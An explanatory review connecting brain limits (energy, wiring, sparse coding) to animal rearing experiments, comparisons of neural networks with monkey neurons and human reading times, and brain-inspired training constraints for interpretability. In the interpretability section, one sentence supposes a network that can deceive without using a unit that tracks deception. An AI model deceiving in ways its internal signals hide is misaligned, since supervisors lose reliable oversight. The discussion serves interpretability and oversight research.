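If sparse coding explains normal edge detectors, it should also produce abnormal cells when its input is abnormal. Hunt and colleagues tested this with three sparse-coding models. They trained each model on 100,000 pairs of small patches, one for each eye, from photographs taken with a two-lens camera. They changed only the patches to imitate each kind of rearing. For example, they blurred away all but one angle to imitate rearing with stripes, and took the two eyes' patches from different places to imitate misaligned eyes.

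The table compares one model's results with the findings in cats. In the model's normal condition, 17% of cells responded almost entirely to one eye.

| Rearing | Findings in cats | Findings in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same stripes for both eyes | More cells prefer the experienced angle | The same, with sharper tuning for that angle |
| Horizontal for one eye, vertical for the other | Fewer cells respond to both eyes, and each eye's cells prefer the angle it saw | The same, with 31% one-eyed cells |
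| One eye covered | Almost no response to the covered eye | No cell responds more to the covered eye |
| Each eye covered in turn | 55% to 91% one-eyed cells | 89% one-eyed cells |
| One eye covered, with some normal vision | Normal sharpness of vision with about 30% normal experience, but poor depth perception | Equal shares for the two eyes with 40% normal input, but fewer two-eyed cells |
| Misaligned eyes | About 80% one-eyed cells | Only 2% of cells respond about equally to both eyes |

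This is good evidence that the altered input caused the altered cells, because nothing else in the model changed. It is weaker evidence for sparse coding, because all three models reproduced the findings about equally well. Hunt and colleagues say the animal data are too limited to choose between the models. Many learning rules also produce edge detectors from normal photographs.

The match also depended on making 10% of the training patches normal in both striped conditions. Without these patches, most oriented cells disappeared from the model. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the normal patches may stand in for structure that the cortex has before the eyes open. If so, the model can predict the effect of experience only if it is given some of the structure that evolution supplied.

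The number of units mattered in one case, when one eye was covered most of the time. The model with half as many units as the others recovered far fewer cells for that eye. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may devote its units only to the most common input. The effect of a rare experience can thus depend on a constraint such as the number of units.

They also proposed a stricter test of sparse coding, in which animals would grow up seeing mostly random dots, a few of them very bright or dark. The models predict that these animals would develop tiny receptive fields with no preferred angle, even if half of what they see is natural. Other kinds of random noise should have much less effect. This result would be harder to explain as the survival of innate edge detectors.

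### Monkeys that never saw a face

Face patches in the temporal cortex of monkeys are a later and more specialised structure than edge detectors. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported raising macaques without any sight of faces. The team's review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes how caregivers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and how dividers hid the other monkeys without blocking their sounds and smells.

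After a year, brain scans of monkeys raised without seeing faces found no face patches. Patches for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. The monkeys later saw faces, but their face-selective regions never became as strong as in normally raised animals. These monkeys had ordinary brains with ordinary limits, so the patches were missing because of the environment. The normal positions of the other patches suggest that something built in, or something common to all monkeys' experience, determines where each patch forms.

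An inborn interest in faces may also be part of the explanation. According to the review *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. A normal infant with this preference will look at faces more often than it would by chance, so evolution can shape the environment statistics that reach the cortex. A network trained on photographs chosen by engineers does not influence its input in this way.

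Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from AlexNet's training data. The network still developed units that responded selectively to faces, though less selectively than those in a normally trained AlexNet, and it was not significantly worse at recognising faces. The apparent conflict with the monkey result may come from the different measures used. A scan finds a face patch only if enough face-selective cells lie close together, whereas a unit in AlexNet is counted wherever it is. The monkeys may have had scattered face-selective cells that a scan would miss.

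### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

Experimenters can also send one kind of input to a part of the cortex that normally receives another. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur described ferrets that had undergone surgery soon after birth. The surgery led nerve fibres from the eyes to grow into the auditory pathway, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

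Cells in the auditory cortex became selective for the angle of a line, about as sharply as cells in the normal visual cortex, and cells with similar preferences grouped together. The map of preferred angles was less orderly than in the visual cortex. Connections within the auditory cortex also came to partly resemble those in the visual cortex.

The auditory cortex developed orientation selectivity without a special design for vision. Its input must have been a large part of the cause, since ordinary auditory cortex does not need to represent the angles of lines. But the auditory and visual cortex have similar layers and the same kinds of cell, and both have to save energy and wiring, so the experiment can't show that input would be enough without these constraints. The less orderly map could come from features specific to the auditory cortex, or from the unusual route the signals took.

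### Mice with less food

Restricting an animal's food changes its energy supply without changing what it sees. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) gave adult male mice less food for two to three weeks, until they had lost 15% of their weight. The mice ate their fill before each recording so that immediate hunger would not affect the results.

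When food-restricted mice watched films of natural scenes, the excitatory currents in cells of their primary visual cortex were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice. The calculated energy needed to reverse these currents was also 29% lower. Measurements with a fluorescent sensor confirmed that the cortex used energy more slowly. The cells fired as many spikes as in well-fed mice, so the saving came from synapses.

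Cells maintained their firing rate by becoming more sensitive. Their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level that triggers a spike, and a given current changed the voltage 22% more. But random fluctuations also had more effect. For example, suppose the spike threshold is 1 unit above rest, and a cell's preferred angle raises the voltage by 0.8 on average and another angle by 0.4. If the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance of crossing the threshold is 16% for the preferred angle and 0.13% for the other. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the chances are 25% and 2.3%, so the cell is much less selective.

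Padamsey and colleagues found that orientation tuning was 32% broader in the food-restricted mice. A model like this one, using the measured voltages and fluctuations, predicted 36%. A decoder could still tell outdoor scenes from scenes of the home cage, but it was worse at distinguishing similar scenes from one place. In a water maze where mice had to swim towards one of two striped patterns, food-restricted mice did as well as the others when the patterns' orientations differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5.

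Scarce energy therefore reduced the precision of the representation more than it changed its content. Cells still preferred particular angles, and only fine distinctions became less accurate. We would expect this if the environment determines the features and physical limits mainly affect their precision.

The experiment supports the energy explanation of predictive coding less directly. The energy-saving networks used stronger inhibition to save energy, but the mice did not, because their inhibitory currents shrank in proportion to their excitatory ones. The researchers did not test whether the mice suppressed predictable images more than unpredictable ones. A 2024 modelling study, *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, found that weakening synapses, as the mice did, is a good way for a network to adapt when energy is scarce.

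Ten days of treatment with leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored normal tuning in food-restricted mice. The cortex therefore seems to reduce its precision in response to low leptin, which signals that fat stores are small, and not simply because it lacks energy. The weight that a normative model gives to energy may then be partly an outcome of evolution, like the noise of synapses. A milder diet may have a different effect, since one study found that visual cortex was more adaptable in rats whose weight gain was only slowed.

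A follow-up, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, compared the sexes after the same 15% weight loss.

| Change with food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
| Rate of energy use in the visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
| Orientation selectivity | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

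The imaging data for males came from the earlier study, so they do not replicate it independently. The groups were also too small to compare the sexes directly, so the effect may be smaller in females. Females needed a larger cut in food than males (39% against 27%) to lose the same share of their weight, yet their leptin fell less. If the difference between the sexes is real, it is further evidence that the cortex responds to the body's fat stores rather than to the amount of food eaten.

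## Where AI systems without the brain's limits match people and where they depart

A mouse on a restricted diet has less energy than usual, but even a well-fed mouse's brain has tight limits. Most AI systems have much looser limits, yet they learn from text and photographs of the world people live in. Any trait that people have because of the brain's limits should therefore be weaker or missing in AI systems.

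### Limited time, computation and communication

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, made this prediction about human thinking in general. People have limited time, computation, and communication. They must learn within one lifetime and think with one brain of fixed capacity, and they cannot copy its contents into another brain. Griffiths traces familiar human traits to these limits. Learning from a few examples saves time, splitting a problem into subgoals saves computation, and language and teaching partly make up for the inability to copy.

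AI systems can escape all three limits. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person talking non-stop would need more than 5,000 years to say that many. Engineers can also add computation and copy what one system has learned into another. Griffiths illustrates the difference with the Rubik's cube. A computer with a gigantic table of stored solutions can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves. The fastest people need about 50, but their methods fit in a short booklet and go through subgoals such as finishing one side.

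Resource rationality is the approach behind the argument about computation. It explains a way of thinking as the one that maximises

value of the answers − cost of the computation

Suppose a careful method is right 95% of the time and takes 10 steps, while a quick rule is right 80% of the time and takes 2. If a right answer is worth 1 and each step subtracts a fixed penalty, the careful method is better only when the penalty is less than 0.15/8, or about 0.019. A person with a penalty of 0.03 per step should use the quick rule, while a machine with a penalty of 0.001 should use the careful method on the same problems. This penalty corresponds to λ in a normative model and raises the same identifiability problem. Halving the value of a right answer favours the quick rule as much as doubling the penalty, so we can't tell from someone's use of the rule which of the two caused it.

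Griffiths expects AI systems to resemble people where they face human limits, for example when software has to adapt to a new user from little data. His argument does not establish how large the differences should be elsewhere. Researchers have measured these differences most closely in vision and reading.

### Accurate image networks and the monkey visual cortex

In a 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues, more accurate image networks were better at predicting activity in the monkey inferior temporal cortex. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this was no longer true. They tested 135 networks on recordings from face-selective parts of that area in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but at many positions relative to its gaze, so the recordings showed which parts of an image drove the neurons.

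The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the worse it tended to predict the neurons. Extra training data, transformers, training without labels and adversarial training made no difference. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, but the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds.

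*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) puts the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Below it, networks that were more accurate or had more training data predicted neurons' responses better. The best networks at the turning point explained about half of the variance in those responses. Above it, none of a network's size, depth, architecture or training data explained how well it predicted them.

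Part of this decline may come from how Linsley and colleagues plotted it. Their trend lines run through the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and neural prediction. Among those networks, a more accurate one predicts neurons less well, so the lines would slope down even if the two scores were unrelated. The paper also reports that the correlation between the scores turned negative, which is better evidence of a decline. But its example of EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, shows stagnation more than decline, since EVA-02 predicted neurons as well as a small network from 2019.

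These networks came ready-made and differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained over 600 networks themselves, varying architecture, size and the number of training images. They scored each network on how well it predicted neurons in four visual areas, and on how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. With C as the amount of training computation, in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves were

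neurons: 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behaviour: 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

On these curves, where a perfect score is 1, the score for neurons levels off at 0.48 while the score for behaviour keeps rising. Using 10,000 times as much computation closes 77% of the remaining gap to 0.48 for neurons and 42% of the remaining gap to 1 for behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

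Adding training images improved the networks' match to the brain more than adding connections did, but the choice of images mattered. Networks trained only on photographs of places matched less well than the overall trend predicted, and training on handwritten digits improved the match very little. With enough data, different architectures leveled off at about the same degree of match, which is consistent with all of them lacking something a brain has. This could be a physical limit or an animal's continuous, moving visual experience, and the study varied neither.

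An experiment by Linsley and colleagues provides direct evidence about the cause of the mismatch. They trained six networks to rely on the parts of photographs that people had marked as important for recognising the object. These networks predicted the responses of the monkey neurons better than any of the other networks did, and still recognised objects well. They had ordinary architectures and no penalty on energy or wiring, so the mismatch must have come partly from training on labelled photographs, which favours strategies such as using the background. However, people made the markings, so the networks could have picked up some effects of human limits from them.

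The trend does not appear in every comparison. Larger versions of DINOv3 predicted human brain activity slightly better than smaller ones, although the scores came from functional MRI, not single neurons. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) gives a reason for caution about any such score, arguing that networks may predict neural responses better as they grow while computing in a less brain-like way.

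### Larger language models and reading times

Readers spend longer on words they did not expect. A language model's surprisal for a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that word based on the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. To compare a model with readers, researchers fit reading times using simple properties such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the fit improves.

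Until about 2020, language models that predicted text better also predicted human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite within three families of models, which ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They tested the models on the reading times of 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and on the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model fitted best and each larger one fitted worse. The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and names.

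Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute language models' better-than-human word prediction to two kinds of memory. Models remember much more of what they have read than people do. A model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace can easily predict "Tupelo" where many readers can't. Models also keep every earlier word of the current text available without decay, so they predict a repeated passage almost perfectly. People's reading speeds up much less on the repetition than those predictions imply.

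Both explanations have some experimental support. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the amount of training text and found that most models predicted human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, and Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion. The best amount is roughly 20 times what the child encountered, but only about 1/7,500 of Llama 3's training text.

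Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) limited the short-term memory of 40 English and Japanese language models by removing earlier words from their input (*Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*). The table gives the improvement in fit to gaze durations per word, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Sentence so far | Previous word only |
|---|---|---|
| English, 1.6 billion connections | 5.6 | 7.4 |
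| English, 774 million | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| English, 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| English, 29 million | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Japanese, 335 million | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Japanese, 29 million | 10.7 | 12.8 |

In English, cutting the context to one previous word improved the match to people most for the larger models and not at all for the smallest. This removed the disadvantage of size, but it did not make large models match people much better than small models that read the whole sentence so far. In Japanese, even the smallest model improved. The architecture and weights stayed the same, so the change in available context caused the improvement. But people use more than one previous word when they predict the next, so a one-word window cannot be a realistic model of human memory.

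### A limit on time instead of memory

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer an explanation that doesn't require forgetting. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the N400, a brain signal linked to retrieving a word's meaning, appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes therefore often have to leave a word before the brain has fully worked out what came before it. The timing of eye movements can depend only on quickly available information, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. These are n-gram statistics, or counts of short word sequences.

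In tests of three families of language models, the largest with 12 billion connections, at many stages of training, a model's surprisal fitted reading times better the more closely it resembled n-gram statistics. In one family, both the resemblance and the fit peaked after about 2 billion tokens. Surprisal from simple counts of single words and pairs did not fit worse when the counts came from larger collections, up to trillions of tokens. A large amount of text therefore does not worsen the fit in itself, but seems to do so by letting a model learn complicated patterns that the eyes have no time to use.

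If this is right, a human limit does produce the difference, but the difference is in an early stage of reading, not in what the reader finally understands. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) support this view in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. They calculated surprisal from the inner layers of 21 models, as if each layer were the last, and found that inner layers of the larger models fitted human data at least as well as small models did.

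The best depth depended on the task. For one set of stories, surprisal from layers between 20% and 40% of a model's depth improved the fit to key-press reading times by 23.8 on average, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth of layers. In a slower task on the same stories, where people chose the right next word from two options, the earlier layers improved the fit by 4.3 and the last fifth by 31.8. Results for the N400 varied more between datasets. Averaging over layers also avoids the chance advantage that deeper models have when researchers pick the best layer. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found a related pattern in five languages, where the activity of early layers best predicted the first moments of looking at a word, but the final surprisal better predicted the total time.

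Large language models may therefore go through a stage that resembles fast human reading and then process the text further. Comparing only their output with human reading would miss that stage.

A recent experiment makes the original finding less general. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with three eye-movement datasets. The table gives the improvement in fit to total reading time for three of the models. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the datasets differ in size.

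| Text | 14 million connections | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel, but the largest models did worse on the other texts. N-gram statistics helped explain the news and encyclopedia results but not the novel results. All the readers had human memories and eyes, so a fixed human limit cannot by itself explain why the effect of model size changed direction. The kind of text must also matter, or the readers must have differed between the sets.

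### Words for colours and categories

Unlike the limits in vision and reading, which lie inside one person, Griffiths' third limit is on communication between people. Colour words are the best-studied case. People can distinguish a very large number of colours, but most languages have only a few common words for them. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues treated naming as compression. A speaker who sees a colour picks a word, and a listener guesses the colour from it. More words make the guess more accurate but require the speaker to keep more distinctions. If all words are equally common, naming a colour takes 1.58 bits in a language with 3 colour words and 3.46 bits in one with 11.

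Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy at each level of complexity and compared it with colour-naming data from over a hundred languages. The languages' naming systems were close to this limit and differed mainly in complexity. The account combines a constraint on the channel between speaker and listener with the structure of human colour perception, so it is a normative model of the same form as efficient coding.

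In a 2025 study, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with people, using lists of everyday items that psychologists had sorted into categories such as birds and furniture. The models' embeddings reproduced the broad categories well above chance, but were much worse at reflecting which members people find typical, such as a robin rather than a penguin. By the researchers' measure, the models' categories were also more efficiently compressed than people's, although nothing forces the models to speak briefly.

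The measure probably favours the models, because it rewards categories whose members lie close together in the embeddings, and the researchers found the models' categories by clustering those embeddings. Suppose a sparrow, a robin, a penguin and a seal lie at 0, 1, 7 and 8 on a line that mostly reflects where animals live. Pairing the sparrow with the robin and the penguin with the seal gives an average squared distance from the group's centre of 0.25. Grouping the three birds together and leaving the seal alone, as people do, gives 7.17. People's grouping counts as inefficient here only because the line leaves out feathers and ancestry.

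Language models also learn colour words and categories from text in which people have already done the compressing, so their resemblance to people in these cases does not count against Griffiths' argument.

### The limits AI systems have

AI systems also have limits, but different ones from the brain's. One is width, the number of units in a layer. When a model needs many more features than it has units, it represents several features with overlapping patterns of the same units, which researchers call superposition. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed this in very small networks that had to pass features through a narrow layer and rebuild them.

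When features rarely occurred together, a network with two units in the narrow layer could store five features as directions 72 degrees apart, in a pentagon. Reading out one feature picks up 31% of the strength of each neighbouring feature, because cos 72° is 0.31. The network can ignore a signal that weak by setting a threshold, but errors arise when several features are active at once. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the other four accompanies a given feature is 3.9%. If each is present half the time, it is 94%. As in efficient coding, features share units because of both a constraint (the narrow layer) and an environment statistic (how rarely features occur together).

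Neurons with mixed selectivity may reflect a similar shortage in brains. But a brain also uses energy for every active neuron, while an ordinary network's loss doesn't penalize active units. The shortage also eases as networks grow, because two random directions in a layer of d units typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.13 for 64 units and 0.016 for 4,096.

A language model's context window limits how much text it can use at once. Current windows range from tens of thousands of tokens to millions. Text inside the window does not fade with time, although the model may use it badly, and text beyond the window is lost completely. People forget gradually, and what they remember depends partly on its meaning. A hard limit of a million tokens therefore does little to make a model process text as a person does.

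The cost of serving a model to its users is closer to the brain's energy limit. In the standard transformer, each token draws on every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers save money by storing weights with fewer bits, activating only part of the network for each token, or training a small model to copy a large one. Activating part of the network resembles the sparse activity of the cortex, and storing weights with fewer bits reduces precision, as scarce food did in the mouse cortex. But developers usually choose these savings for the whole system, and the network is not trained with a penalty on each unit's activity. Serving cost can therefore limit a model's size or precision without causing it to learn to suppress predictable input.

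### How far this evidence reaches the models of 2026

None of the experiments above measured a frontier model of 2026. The newest network named in Linsley and colleagues' vision tests dates from 2023. The largest language models in the reading studies have 66 billion connections and date from 2022. The 2026 reading experiments used smaller models, partly because they needed copies saved throughout training. Llama 3 appears only as an example of how much text a recent model learns from. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests on many commercial systems, because the tests require access to the model's internal activity or the probability it gives to every word of a fixed text.

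The mismatch between recent models and human readers could be larger or smaller than the older models suggest. Recent models have more training text and longer contexts, so Oh and Linzen's reasons for the mismatch should apply more strongly. But the Chinese results show that the effect of model size can reverse depending on the text, and the inner layers of a large model may still fit readers well. Developers also train commercial models further to follow instructions. According to Kuribayashi and colleagues, earlier studies found that this training had opposite effects on the match to brain data and the match to behaviour, so the trend for models that only predict text may not hold for commercial models.

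## Giving AI systems brain-like limits to make them easier to understand

If some of the brain's structure comes from limits that AI systems lack, engineers could impose similar limits on AI systems, partly to make them easier to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, which is harder when features share units. A limit that discouraged this sharing might produce a network that people can follow step by step.

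"Easier to understand" can mean different things. Some researchers want tidy circuits, in which a few units and connections carry out each task. Others want units that track concepts people use, such as the size of an animal. People who supervise an AI system want reliable oversight, the ability to predict from its internal activity what it will do in untested situations. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A five-unit circuit is tidy even if nobody has a word for what its units respond to. A unit that tracks deception is of limited use to a supervisor if the network can also deceive without it.

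### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They point out that rearranging the units in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights, so ordinary training has no reason to put related units together. Their method gives every unit a position and minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

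where w is the weight of a connection and d its length. The spatially embedded recurrent networks used a similar penalty with an extra term for communicability. Liu and colleagues also swap two units in the same layer whenever this shortens the wiring. Swaps can remove long connections that gradual changes to the weights would leave in place.

One network was trained to compute one formula from two of its four inputs and another formula from the other two. After training, it had split into two separate halves, one for each formula. Another network learned to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, and its wiring formed three branches. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the branches seem to combine their answers. On a further problem, a network trained with a sparsity penalty that ignored distance was sparse but not modular, and it was less accurate than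 one trained with the full method.

| Task | Ordinary training | With the length penalty and swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with an intermediate step (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Adding on a 59-hour clock (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Recognising handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but that means a third more errors. Liu and colleagues judged interpretability mostly by looking at a drawing of the network, and that drawing depends partly on chance. When they added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights, the modules mostly stayed in place, but the wiring after the second layer changed noticeably.

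Sparse wiring did not always make units easy to interpret either. A small transformer had to infer a slope from one example and apply it to a new number. Several of its units correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone, and pairs of units encoded it nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues describe all of these as toy problems and leave open whether the method works at larger scale.

### Setting almost all weights to zero

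Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections instead of their length in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this rule until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Neurons in the brain also connect to only a small share of other neurons, but Gao and colleagues chose the rule to make circuits readable, not to imitate a brain.

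They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model with the same loss on the training data.

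The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from one place in a text to another, then carries the type of mark to the end of the quotation.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of another circuit by using it to predict the model's mistakes. To determine how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Two opening brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. They therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network intact. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

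The shared failure suggests that the dense and sparse models learned similar methods from the same kind of text. Limiting connections may have made the sparse model's method easier to find without changing it much.

The test with long lists came closest to oversight of all the experiments, because the researchers used a circuit to predict behaviour they had not yet observed. But the behaviour was just closing brackets, and interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day. For a third task, tracking the type of a variable, they found a circuit they could only partly understand.

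When the number of non-zero weights was held fixed, larger models were more capable and easier to interpret. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still lists this difficulty and adds that sparse training needs much more computation.

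### Explaining one weight at a time

A small circuit for a chosen task could still contain weights that do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on text sampled from all of a model's training data. For each weight, they set it to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule describing those places, and tested the rule on new text.

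Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, so those places account for 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.009, so the remaining places account for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

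| Model | Non-zero weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they share a design and training data and differ in sparsity. The sparsity limit raised the share of non-zero weights with a robust rule about sixfold, but 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still had none. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Some rules correspond to familiar ideas, such as verbs of speaking like "called" and "shouted", but others are little more than lists of tokens. All four models are tiny by 2026 standards.

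### Maps of related units

Topographic language models apply the approach of the topographic image networks to text. For *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next word, with an extra loss that encouraged smooth patterns of response across a two-dimensional sheet of units. Clusters of units came to respond to groups of texts with recognisable meanings, and the layout closely matched that of the human language system.

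*Topoformer* (2025) reports similar maps in a model trained to fill in missing words, without a significant drop in performance. It used spatial limits on how units connect instead of a smoothness loss. This result and the accuracy of the TopoNets image models suggest that maps may reduce performance only slightly, at least at these scales.

*Topoformer* also argues that spatial organisation makes the brain easier to interpret than ordinary networks. A map helps someone find the units that respond to verbs, for example, but the layout alone doesn't explain what the network does with them. Researchers could test the benefit by asking people the same questions about two matched networks, only one with a map, and comparing their answers.

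Smoothness and sparse weights also favour different arrangements. A smoothness loss can spread one feature over many neighbouring units, while Gao and colleagues' sparsity limit discourages a network from using more units than it needs for a concept. Both constraints have a counterpart in the brain, so making a network more brain-like does not always make its circuits simpler.

### Non-negative activity and one factor per unit

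Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that non-negative activity and a limited energy supply together encourage each unit to track a single factor, such as an object's colour or position.

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are each equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1. Two units can encode them with activities e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1, where the added constants prevent negative activity. The units' average squared activities sum to 2.67. Two units that mix the factors could carry the same information with activities 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4 and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4. Each mixed unit needs a larger constant because both of its terms can reach their lowest values together. The sum rises to 4.59, so the units that each encode one factor use less energy.

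Whittington and colleagues proved that representing factors in separate units is best when activity is a linear function of the factors, under certain conditions on the data and the output weights. The published proof omitted the linearity requirement. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, they corrected the proof and added a counterexample with four units. Two of the units carry the positive and negative parts of e₁ + e₂, and the other two do the same for e₁ − e₂. These units need no constants and use half as much energy as the best linear code.

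The four units in the counterexample would use exactly the same amount of energy if they carried the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂ instead, so it doesn't show that mixing is better in general. In this case, the energy limit doesn't favor units that people can interpret. Most practical networks are nonlinear, so the evidence that they separate factors comes from experiments.

In those experiments, networks with non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights separated the factors. Removing any one of these limits caused the networks to mix them. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not separate the factors. On a standard test with images that vary in six ways, the method separated the factors about as well as established methods, and often better, while still reconstructing the images accurately. When the inputs were nonlinear mixtures of the factors, only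 the later layers of a deep network separated them.

Separation also depends on the data, mainly on whether extreme values of the factors occur together, as Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. Suppose two uncorrelated factors range from −1 to 1, and one unit adds them. If both can be at their lowest at once, the unit needs a constant of 2 to keep its activity from going negative, and the square of that constant is 4. Two separate units need constants of 1 each, and the squares add up to 2, so separating the factors uses less energy. If the sum of the factors never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so mixing uses less energy.

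In a linear network, removing a single data point was enough to turn separate units into mixed ones. The exact condition does not depend on how strongly the model penalises weights relative to activity. Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in a nonlinear network that identified which region of an image contained a bright pixel and the pixel's position within that region. The network separated the two factors only when it had the biological limits and the data included the extreme combinations; otherwise it mixed them.

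These networks are small, but the experiment varied both the limits and the data. Its result also matters for concepts such as an animal's weight and height, which people distinguish. Because few animals are both very tall and very light, a network that saves energy may mix the two, even though its limits resemble a brain's. Engineers who want separate concepts may need both a penalty and training data that includes unusual combinations.

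### Training on human data instead

A more direct way to get human-like representations is to train a network to match data from people. In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with people's judgements of which objects are similar. Other researchers use brain recordings.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied convolutional networks that learned to match functional MRI responses from seven areas of the human visual system. These networks resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones, and those that matched later areas resisted best. Networks that matched random signals, or responses to the wrong images, were less robust. The benefit therefore came from information in the brain data, not simply from adding another training target.

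Shao and colleagues then looked for what made the brain-trained networks robust. People recognise objects mainly from a band of medium-scale detail, known as the human channel. The more a brain-trained network relied on this band, the more robust it was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. To test whether that reliance caused the robustness, the researchers trained other networks to use the band by scrambling the detail outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. These networks came to rely more on the band, but they became less robust than ordinary networks.

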